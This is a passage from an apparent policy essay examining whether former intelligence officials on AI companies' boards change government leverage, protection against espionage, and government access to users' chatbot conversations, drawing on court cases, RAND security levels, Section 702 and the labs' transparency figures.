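If the government can use the law against any American lab, whoever its directors are, then the appointments do little to endanger users or protect the labs.

The government can influence AI labs without relying on former officials at those companies. Courts can order a lab to produce records, the Commerce Department can restrict exports of advanced chips and models, and the Pentagon can award or cancel contracts. An executive order also required companies that trained large models to share their safety test results with the government, until the next president revoked it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at the most advanced AI. Company directors had no vote on issuing or revoking it. The intelligence agencies can also influence the labs through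 the Director of National Intelligence, who is in charge of White House AI policy.

Anthropic's experience supports the view that these appointments matter little. Its council included former CIA and Pentagon leaders, but in early 2026 the Pentagon still declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic insisted on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons. The designation is an official finding that a supplier endangers national security.

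The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) then asked a federal appeals court to accept a brief supporting Anthropic's request for temporary relief, in order to stress the importance of the company's stand against domestic surveillance (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Two civil-liberties organisations thus sided with a company whose advisers included former CIA and NSA leaders. Predicting the company's policy from those advisers' old jobs would probably have given the wrong answer.

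Senator Warner had welcomed Nakasone's appointment but did not treat it as a sufficient safeguard. In March 2026 he and five other senators sent OpenAI nine questions about its military work, and sent much the same questions to Amazon and xAI (Senator Warner's office, 2026). One question was whether engineers with security clearances had a way to report misuse to executives who lacked clearances. The senators wrote that the "ultimate responsibility" for binding safeguards rests with Congress.

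Some critics conclude that AI needs formal public control. When Krauss complained about OpenAI's board, another subscriber replied that nobody should expect company boards to serve the public interest, and cited Boeing and Tesla. EFF wants enforceable legal limits and more transparency, Abiri wants stronger regulation, and Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to decide how much risk is acceptable.

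A more drastic option is a single AI project under government direction. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in its 2024 report. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that the government could achieve something close to nationalisation without taking ownership of the labs. Company boards would then matter even less, but the state would have more control over AI, which Snowden would have little reason to welcome.

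The view that appointments matter little is more convincing about what the government can force a lab to do than about what a lab does willingly. No law required OpenAI to sign its agreement with the Pentagon, and a company that receives a doubtful order can obey at once or fight it in court. Executives and directors make these choices, and a former official's advice could sway them either way.

### Agent, outlook and signal

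Critics often fail to distinguish three claims: that an appointee acts for the old agency, that the appointee shares its outlook, and that the appointment shows where the company is heading. Snowden's "only one reason" could mean any of them. But a director can be loyal to OpenAI and still think like an NSA officer, and a company can appoint a general to attract military business without the general influencing anything.

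Showing that an appointee acts for an agency would require evidence of a particular act, such as an instruction, a payment or a decision the appointee pushed through at the agency's request. One LessWrong commenter imagined OpenAI trading user data to the NSA for contracts and protection from safety regulation, but called this a "more cynical interpretation" and offered no evidence. Snowden's posts offered none either. The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be in another industry, because people who knew of a classified arrangement could not lawfully reveal it. But an agency that can compel a company to hand over data has little need to risk using a director as its agent.

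A shared outlook is more plausible and harder to measure. Eckstein and colleagues mention the fear of "cultural capture", in which officials come to see things as the industry does. Critics of the labs fear the reverse, that companies will come to see things as officials do. Mulligan wrote in March 2026 that she "would want to work with NSA if the right safeguards were in place". She also told a questioner that the Pentagon had no legal authority to gather or analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept noted that a declassified 2022 intelligence report had described the Pentagon collecting such data. Her mistake could have come from a habit of trusting the government or from a wish to defend the contract.

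People with similar careers disagree with her, however. They include Carson, Snowden, who worked for the NSA, and Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department. Rozenshtein said OpenAI could clarify matters only by releasing the contract. Better evidence would come from comparing how directors with and without a security background voted on the same decisions, and checking whether their votes changed the result. Companies rarely publish such votes. Even with them, a researcher would have to rule out that the company had picked people who already agreed with it.

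The appointment is a signal only if the company's later conduct matches it. Rogelberg reported that OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, appointed Nakasone that June and later in the year formed a partnership with the defence company Anduril to counter drones. The Pentagon agreement followed in February 2026. The appointment fits this move towards military work but cannot have started it, because OpenAI had changed its policy five months earlier.

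Another LessWrong commenter thought OpenAI's board resembled that of Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, and suggested that eminent directors might signal nothing of substance. Comparing labs with and without such directors would test this better than looking at a single company's dates. But there are only a few leading labs, and they all have other reasons to want government business.

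## Whether former officials make AI companies harder to spy on

Employees have stolen secrets from AI companies, but prosecutors have had more trouble proving that a foreign government was behind a theft. Nobody has measured whether hiring former intelligence officials prevents theft.

### What the cases establish

The best-proven theft was at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, the software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described the chips, networks and software Google uses to train large models. During that time, Ding was also setting up a company in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government.

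Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the trial judge threw out all seven espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. Witnesses in Congress still cite the case as a warning about Chinese espionage, but the court upheld only theft by an employee with business plans in China.

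The OpenAI case has not reached a verdict. Around 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, in an executive conference room. It had been there for about two days, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. Prosecutors charged him with one offence, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

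Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage, and the government hasn't said whether it thinks he acted alone, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reported that prosecutors allege he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son. His lawyer says the official is a relative by marriage. A Saudi royal had also tried to recruit him for a new AI company, so the motive could have been commercial even if the allegations are true.

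Prosecutors did allege state direction in a case they announced on 18 November. They accuse Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and stalking employees of Palantir, a software and defence company. Durns (2026) reports in *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* that the FBI recovered a notebook that listed ten employees' home addresses and assessed their strengths and weaknesses. These allegations are also untested, and Palantir is not an AI lab.

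The Financial Times drew several of these cases together on 24 November in the investigation that Constantin summarises. Its account of the labs' defences relies on a person familiar with each company's plans, so it is better evidence of what the companies fear than of what spies have achieved. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it had already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. It added that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they joined. In that passage, Anthropic gave no numbers, named no country and did not say whether any impostor got a job.

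Applicants with invented identities are a known problem elsewhere in the technology industry. CrowdStrike attributes 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions at technology companies to North Koreans who got remote IT jobs this way (SME Channels' *CrowdStrike Report Warns AI Race Is Fueling a New Wave*). In an interactive intrusion, a person operates the victim's systems directly. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, and its figure covers the whole technology sector, not AI labs specifically.

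At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away after 2001. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports no new theft from a lab in their testimony. The witnesses are well placed to judge the threat, but they share the professional outlook of the agencies that would receive more money.

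The public cases probably understate the problem. In *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026), former FBI officials say that companies and the government have sometimes played down suspected espionage to protect a firm's business. A company that discovers a spy has good reason to dismiss the person quietly.

### How well labs can protect their models

The usual standard is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. It identifies 38 ways of stealing a model's weights and defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last. Each level adds to the measures of the one below.

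| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary precautions, such as multi-factor login and prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers; good industry practice across the company |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies of the weights, on closely monitored systems; few people with access; an insider-threat programme; outside teams that attempt break-ins |
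| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | Weights that stay encrypted even while the model runs; much stricter isolation and physical security |
| SL5 | A leading state's highest-priority operations | Networks cut off from the outside; physical limits on how fast data can leave; special hardware that runs the model but cannot release its weights |

For SL3, the middle level, Nevo and colleagues imagine about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. For SL5, the top level, they imagine a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

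Labs don't publish an independently checked security level. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, was more optimistic, guessing that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Nobody seems to think any lab has reached SL5. A task force that includes engineers from the labs hopes to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). If these estimates are roughly right, a major intelligence service that made a lab's model weights a priority could probably steal them.

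The levels also leave out much of what spies want. A lab's discoveries about how to train better models are in documents, code and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* therefore proposes a separate set of five levels for such knowledge and counts 44 ways of stealing it. A recorder behind a television cannot copy weights, but it could pick up this kind of secret, so the former officers' experience with human spies is more useful here.

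### What intelligence veterans can add

The most obvious way former officials can help is by vetting job applicants. A private employer can check an applicant's identity, work history and criminal record. Government investigators can also question acquaintances about foreign contacts and search intelligence files. A former investigator can use the same methods at an AI company but no longer has access to those files.

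Several proposals would therefore bring the government into private hiring. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the House Intelligence Committee that agencies should give the leading labs "investigative and vetting support" (Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*). He would keep stronger obligations for companies that receive secret information or sensitive contracts, and did not want to turn every promising start-up into a classified contractor. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research, also calls for vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs, and they disclose that Irregular could profit from their recommendations.

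Vetting people when they are hired misses those who turn to spying later. Ding had worked at Google for three years before he began copying files. Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025, a month before the FBI veteran Aristedes Mahairas took over corporate security, so Alfozan's hiring does not show whether Mahairas's methods work.

Intelligence agencies limit the damage from a bad hire by showing people only the secrets they need for their work. OpenAI has adopted a version called "information tenting", according to Futurism, which cited an earlier Financial Times report. It lets fewer employees know about sensitive projects and restricts where they can discuss them. Fingerprint scanners control some doors. Constantin reported that Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI's tenting was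 in the news by July 2025, a year after Nakasone arrived but before Mahairas did, so Mahairas did not introduce it, although he may have improved it.

Former officers may be most useful in counterintelligence. Someone who has recruited agents abroad knows how an intelligence service chooses a target, looks for debts or grievances, and starts with a harmless request. Such a person would understand more than a network engineer would from the notebook that the FBI says it took from D'iu. Executives also need advice from people with this experience. US officials suspect that a businesswoman who had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang told House committee leaders that he did not believe she was a spy, and China's foreign ministry called the claim unsubstantiated, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

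"Internal risk" teams apply the same knowledge to a company's own staff. Software can flag an engineer who uploads hundreds of files to a private account, as Ding did for about a year. An investigator then has to work out whether the engineer is stealing or just careless, which takes interviewing skill and some restraint.

OpenAI's discovery of the recorder within about two days is the best public sign that a lab's internal security can work. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI has not explained whether the staff who found it were searching for such devices or came across it by chance. The case also exposed a weakness, since prosecutors say the engineer had no authority to enter the room.

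### What engineers have to do

Most of the measures in RAND's levels are engineering work. A former CIA officer can advise a lab to keep its weights on fewer machines, but engineers have to redesign the systems so that researchers can still work. Gekker and colleagues' experts put encrypted computing and tamper-proof hardware for weights among their top ten priorities, but not personnel vetting. However, they ranked a government strategy to deter foreign theft first and better sharing of threat information second.

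OpenAI's difficulties show how much the two kinds of work depend on each other. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Most of the company's code was in one store, and anyone with access could read details of projects they didn't work on. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work, including the weights, in separate stores with strict controls. Prosecutors say that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Physical measures such as turnstiles and tented rooms do little to stop an employee who can get the same information from a chatbot.

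Some copying needs no insider. In "distillation", a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Feith told the committee that foreign groups, mainly Chinese, had done this through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Intelligence veterans might help identify who is behind the accounts, but engineers have to detect and block them.

### Whether a board seat helps

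OpenAI appears to have needed a director who would press for better security. Reuters' sources said that employees took their warnings to senior managers and the board, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Reuters does not say when this happened, so Nakasone may not yet have been a director. In August 2026, more than two years after Nakasone joined the board, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. Nakasone may have pressed for this for months or had nothing to do with it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what its Safety and Security Committee asked for and when.

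For everything else, a lab can hire staff or call the government. A company doesn't need a general on its board to report a crime. Google worked with the FBI on the Ding case, and federal agents made their arrest at OpenAI about nine days after staff found the recorder. The agencies also approach labs themselves. A new CIA unit briefs them on where China's AI work is advancing or struggling, according to a Washington Post report cited in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026). Those briefings are more about China's progress than about spies inside the labs, but they show that secret information can reach a company through official channels.

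The official routes are patchy, however. Defense One noted that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, as it has for quantum research. According to IANS, the New York Times reported on 2 December that the administration had disbanded a strike force against technology theft. Feith said that the founder of a company facing a suspicious foreign approach should know whom to call, which implies that many do not, and a former official on staff would know. At the highest levels, Belfield argued, labs may also need direct help from intelligence agencies. Someone has to manage that relationship.

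None of this requires a vote. The years of complaints suggest that OpenAI's management needed pressure from its board in 2024. That supports the decision to appoint Nakasone, but it doesn't show that his appointment solved the problem.

### The costs

Foreign-born researchers are likely to suffer the most personally. After the arrest at OpenAI, employees used the company's internal messaging system to discuss whether the Trump administration would press it to stop hiring foreigners. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued that the industry should concentrate on hiring US citizens. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had already cited Anthropic's staff with ties to China in court papers that March. A lab that followed Luckey and Maguire's advice could lose much of its talent. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said in April that only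 half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, and called foreign hires a "national strategic asset".

The usual reply is that security teams should monitor conduct rather than nationality. Feith suggests monitoring privileged access, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity. The agencies' history supports him. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI were Americans with security clearances, and both sold secrets to Moscow. Their cases also show that the agencies labs now recruit from failed to spot spies among their own staff for years. Still, foreign governments can put pressure on employees' relatives at home, so even under a fair system, security teams will probably question staff of some nationalities more than others.

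Security also slows research. Engineers lose time when they need permission to read a colleague's code, and ideas spread less easily between teams. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. One reply is that a stolen model wipes out the lead a company gained by moving fast. That may not persuade a company that bears the full burden of protection while its rivals bear none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. Common rules would remove the disadvantage, but former officials cannot impose them from inside one company.

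Monitoring may also deter whistleblowers. An employee who gathers evidence that a model is unsafe will copy documents and contact outsiders, which looks much like spying to an internal-risk team. Such a team might look for people like the five who described OpenAI's weaknesses to Reuters, yet their account helped the public judge the company's security. A lab could reduce the danger by barring investigators from tracing complaints made to regulators or Congress, and by having someone outside the security department review each investigation. Feith wants monitoring to protect civil liberties and openness, but such monitoring is hard to design. The harm is also hard to measure, because someone who decides to keep quiet leaves no record.

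### The missing comparison

No public study compares the security of labs that hired former intelligence officials with that of labs that did not. Counting known incidents would not be a reliable way to compare them, because either of two effects could make good security staff appear to cause breaches. A lab that searches its conference rooms for hidden recorders will find more of them than a lab that doesn't, and the labs that attract the most spies have the most reason to hire former officials.

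A useful comparison would need confidential records from several companies, covering the years before and after each hire. The records would need to show attempted and successful thefts, how long each took to discover, how many people had access to model weights, and how much the company spent on security. The same outside team could test every lab once a year by sending in a fake applicant, offering an employee a bribe and trying to copy a dummy set of weights. Researchers could then compare labs that hired from intelligence agencies with labs that spent as much on specialists from banks or cloud companies. Because there are only a handful of leading labs, researchers would probably have to include chipmakers and cloud providers to learn much.

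Companies are unlikely to hand over such records voluntarily, but a regulator or auditor could require them. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, and lists independent verification as one of the essentials. If AI labs were under a similar system, inspectors could collect the results confidentially and publish totals without revealing any one company's weaknesses.

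## Whether former officials widen government access to users' data

An AI company must hand over users' conversations when US law requires it, even if it keeps foreign spies away from its servers. Having a former NSA director on the board doesn't change that duty, but it could affect decisions the law leaves to the company, such as how long to keep conversations, whether to contest a demand and what to share voluntarily.

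### Five routes to a conversation

| Route | Who approves it | What the agency can get | Who tells the user | Whether the company can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant, court order or subpoena | A judge, for warrants and court orders; prosecutors and agencies can issue many subpoenas themselves | Conversations, with a warrant; names, payment details and similar records, with a subpoena or order | The company, unless the law or a court forbids it | It can ask a court to cancel or narrow the demand |
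| National security letter | A senior FBI official, without a judge | Basic account records, but no conversations | Usually nobody, because most letters come with a gag order | It can ask a court to review the letter and the gag |
| Section 702 directive | The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence, under rules that a secret court reviews once a year | Conversations and records of foreigners abroad | Nobody, unless the government uses the material against that person in a legal case | It can go to the secret court, which can also order it to comply |
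| Emergency disclosure | The company | What the company thinks necessary to prevent death or serious injury | The company, sometimes afterwards | Yes |
| Purchase from a data broker | The agency that buys | Whatever is on sale | Nobody | The lab usually has no part in the sale |

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs most demands of the first kind. It covers companies that carry messages and companies that store or process data for the public. Congress wrote it long before AI chatbots were widely used. Stanford CIS (2026), an internet law centre at Stanford University, examined a Homeland Security agent's application for a warrant against OpenAI. The agent treated prompts and responses as the contents of electronic communications, but cited the rules for both types of company without saying which type OpenAI was.

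This uncertainty matters most for voluntary disclosure. The Act bars the companies it covers from voluntarily giving the government the contents of messages, with a few exceptions such as emergencies. If a court ruled that the Act did not cover chatbots, a lab's own privacy policy would become the main limit on what it could voluntarily disclose.

For now the labs behave as if the Act applies. OpenAI (2026) requires American authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent to obtain conversations. It tells users before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. Anthropic also requires valid legal process except in emergencies, and says it may reject demands that are too broad or vague.

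Investigators are finding new uses for warrants. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant that required OpenAI to identify an unknown user from their prompts. Police can also obtain chats without going through the company. In a vandalism case described in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, the suspect gave officers the passcode to a phone that held incriminating ChatGPT conversations.

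### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let agencies select foreign targets abroad without a court order for each one. An official estimate cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) put the number of targets in 2025 at 349,823. According to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), the programme contributed to 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing.

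Congress renewed the law for two years in April 2024. When that period ended, it could agree only on short extensions, first to 30 April 2026 and then to 12 June. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported that the House passed the second extension by 261 votes to 111. Democratic support then collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead ODNI temporarily, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). The law expired on 12 June.

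The surveillance continued. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved new yearly rules on 17 March, and the Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, calculates that these keep the programme lawful until March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that directives already in force continue until they expire. Companies that obey them keep their protection from lawsuits, and those that disobey can be held in contempt of court.

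After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many of the people it can now target would not meet that standard. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to bring the law back. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want it renewed before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and a coalition of 27 groups oppose a quick renewal without reforms, including a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to put the renewal in the annual defence bill.

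Whether AI labs are covered depends on the definition of "electronic communication service provider". In 2022 an unnamed company persuaded the secret court that it did not meet the definition. The judge examined each of the company's services separately, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so a company could be covered for one product but not another. The 2024 law extended the definition to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The Brennan Center treats it as public knowledge that the change was aimed at cloud computing data centres.

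An AI lab probably met even the older definition, which included companies that provide remote computing to the public. The wider definition makes it harder for a lab to argue that it is exempt, because its servers store what users type. No published ruling settles whether AI labs are covered. A lab that received its first directive after June 2026 might argue that the repeal protects only older directives. That argument would probably fail because the yearly authorisation also remains in force.

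### One conversation, followed through each route

Suppose an engineer in Istanbul asks ChatGPT to help with an email about an unpaid invoice. She names the customer, a US citizen in Ohio. Her employer makes drone parts, and an American agency wants to know who buys them.

To get a warrant, investigators would have to convince a judge that her account probably contained evidence of a crime. OpenAI would normally tell her about the demand unless the law forbade it. It would have no reason to tell the man in Ohio, because no account of his is involved, although the agency would now have his name and know about his debt. A director could press the company to contest warrants that cover a whole account when one week of it would be enough. A director could also support deleting conversations sooner, because OpenAI cannot produce a conversation it no longer has. If the engineer lived in Germany,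 her contract would be with OpenAI Ireland, and the company's rules would normally require American police to go through diplomatic channels and Irish law.

A national security letter would give the agency her name and some account records but not the conversation, so it would not reveal the customer. The company would mainly have to decide whether to challenge the letter's gag order. Its directors could make such challenges routine, at some legal expense.

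Section 702 fits this case best. The engineer is a foreigner abroad, and the agency needs only to expect that her account will yield foreign intelligence. No judge considers her individually. Once the conversation is in a government database, an FBI agent with no interest in drones could find it by searching for the American's name. The FBI made 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022 but up slightly from 2024. In February 2025 a federal district judge ruled that such searches need a warrant unless a recognised exception applies. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* notes that this was the first court to rule that way, and the case is on appeal.

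Even if that ruling stands, it will protect only the man in Ohio. The warrant rule that reformers want Congress to pass would also leave the engineer's own data open to search.

A director has little influence over government access to users' data. The board could tell the company's lawyers to challenge doubtful directives, but directives are classified, and a director without the right clearance might never learn that one had arrived. The company also can't use the usual technical defence of encrypting messages so that it cannot read them, as a messaging app can, because a chatbot has to process the text to answer it.

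An unpaid invoice is not an emergency, so OpenAI's rules would require it to refuse a request made through the fourth route. If the engineer had written that she wanted to kill her customer, OpenAI would have to decide how seriously to take the threat, often within hours and based on the agency's description of the danger. Directors can set the standard for these decisions and review them afterwards.

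An agency would find it difficult to buy the conversation, because the large labs do not offer their users' chats to brokers. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that the company does not sell user data. But people now connect chatbots to email, calendars and shopping services, which handle the data they receive under their own policies. If one of those services sold the engineer's invoice to a broker, an agency could buy it without asking a court or OpenAI. A director could insist on stricter terms for connected services, which would affect a great many users.

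### Nakasone's record on surveillance

As NSA director, Nakasone publicly urged the renewal of Section 702 in January 2023, at a forum held by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Doing so was part of his job. David Cohen and Christopher Fonzone, who were also officials at the time and now sit on Anthropic's advisory council, testified for renewal before the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2023.

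The NSA's purchases of internet records are better evidence of Nakasone's judgement, because no law required them. Wyden had held up the confirmation of Nakasone's successor until the agency disclosed what it bought. In a letter that Wyden published in January 2024, Nakasone confirmed that the NSA bought "netflow" records, which show which computers exchanged data and when, but not the content. Some of the records covered traffic entirely within the United States. Nakasone defended the purchases as lawful and useful for protecting defence companies from hackers, and wrote that the NSA did not buy location data from phones known to be in use in the United States.

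Wyden objected that such records can show that someone visited a site for abuse survivors or people in mental distress. For the engineer in Istanbul, they could show that her computer had contacted ChatGPT but not what she had asked. Privacy groups call these purchases the data broker loophole because they let agencies obtain information that might otherwise require a court order. The privacy group EPIC argues in its 2026 commentary that AI makes the loophole more dangerous. Snowden gave a similar warning about the data that agencies already hold.

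The letter shows that in 2023 Nakasone thought it acceptable for the government to obtain Americans' records without a warrant when the law did not require one. He might take the same view of voluntary disclosure at OpenAI. But he was defending his agency's methods at the time, and OpenAI would lose customers who thought it shared too much. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI's board has discussed the subject or what he has argued there.

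### What the labs' counts reveal

Both labs publish the number of government requests they receive, and the figures have grown quickly.

| Company | Period | Requests for conversations | Requests for account records | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
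| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Government requests to OpenAI for users' conversations rose elevenfold in eighteen months, according to the company's report for late 2024 and the newest figures in its *Trust & transparency*. Nakasone was a director throughout, but the rise is weak evidence that he widened access, because ChatGPT gained users over the same period and police learned that chat logs make good evidence. Requests to Anthropic, which has no former agency head on its board, also rose, from none to 22 within a year.

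In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for conversations and 146 of 224 requests for account records. In the same period, Anthropic complied with both of its requests for conversations and 7 of its 20 requests for account records. Anthropic's lower rate for account records could reflect a tougher legal team, but with only 20 requests, it could as easily reflect a few badly drafted subpoenas. OpenAI disclosed data in one of its ten emergency cases, so at least in that period, it did not hand over conversations every time an official claimed that lives were at risk.

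Companies can report secret demands for user data only as ranges, because the law forbids exact numbers. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 national security requests, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic reports a year late, and its range for 2024 was 0 to 99 for both requests and accounts. Because these ranges start at zero, they don't show whether either company received any demands.

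OpenAI reported fewer than 250 affected accounts in half a year, whereas the Section 702 programme had about 350,000 targets in 2025. OpenAI was therefore at most a minor source of compelled intelligence at that time, though one account can hold years of conversations that mention hundreds of other people. The reported figure also leaves out anything the agencies took from a cloud supplier, a phone or an undersea cable.

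These tables also exclude what the companies report on their own initiative. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse for child-abuse material, and Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it but does not require them to look for it. Few people object to these reports, but they show that far more information can leave a lab through its own monitoring than through government requests. If a lab monitored similarly for suspected terrorism or espionage and passed the results to an agency, those disclosures would not appear in the tables of requests.

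### Compulsion and willing help

In June 2013 newspapers published NSA slides, leaked by Edward Snowden, about a programme called PRISM. One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. The companies denied giving the agency direct access. A year later the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the government ran PRISM under Section 702, sending companies identifiers such as email addresses, and that the law required the companies to hand over the matching communications.

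Yahoo had already fought an order under the law that preceded Section 702, and it lost in 2008 after the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. Its users could not know about the case at the time. PRISM is therefore good evidence that the NSA could get what it wanted from a reluctant company, so it does little to support the claim that the agency needed a sympathetic director.

The Washington Post reported in October 2013, based on another leak, that the NSA and its British counterpart had bypassed the companies by tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. Google responded by speeding up its work to encrypt those links. In that case, Google's security staff did more for users' privacy than its lawyers could have, and OpenAI said it wanted Nakasone to help with security.

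Some American companies helped the intelligence agencies more than others did. The New York Times reported in June 2013 that several had discussed building systems to deliver data to the government more efficiently, while Twitter had declined to make the process easier. The strongest case came from documents published in 2015, in which the NSA praised the telephone company AT&T for its "extreme willingness to help". These reports don't establish that former officials on company boards caused the difference, which could also have come from government contracts, long habit or fear of regulators.

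Anthropic's dealings with the government in 2026 are similarly ambiguous. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models. According to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described, the department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to report malicious activity to the government. Nobody served a warrant for this information, but Anthropic could hardly refuse when it risked losing its foreign customers. The government did not need the former CIA and NSA officials on Anthropic's council to get the company to agree.

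Anthropic had also rewritten its privacy policy shortly before the order. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company terms, shows the old and new versions side by side. The old text allowed disclosure to regulators in response to their requests or "to assist in investigations". The new text refers to an "enforceable governmental request", which is stricter. But the new policy also lets Anthropic share data when the company believes in good faith that sharing is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, or to address illegal activity. That is broader than the exception for imminent physical harm in Anthropic's guidance on government requests. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it may forbid some of the sharing that the new policy seems to permit.

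Former officials could make the most difference when a company applies a clause like this. Someone has to decide what counts as serious harm, and a person who spent thirty years looking for threats may see more of them than a privacy lawyer would. The same experience could also help users. Fonzone, as a former general counsel of ODNI, should be able to tell when an agency is asking for more than the law allows. There is no public record of either kind of influence at OpenAI or Anthropic, and no one could detect it from the published counts.

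### Remedies

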